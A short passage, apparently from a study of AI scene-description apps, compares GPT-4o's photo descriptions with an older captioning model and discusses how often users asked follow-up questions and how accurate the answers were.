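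In an earlier study by the same group, a description got full marks if it matched how a human would describe the scene, and only 32% of an older captioning model's descriptions did. GPT-4o's much better average suggests that resembling a human description is no longer the main difficulty, at least for experienced users' everyday photographs.

Participants asked follow-up questions in 68% of the entries. An app could therefore leave guesses about rank or family out of its first description and discuss them only if the reader asks. But the reader would then rely on the app's answers to questions, which were much less accurate than its descriptions.
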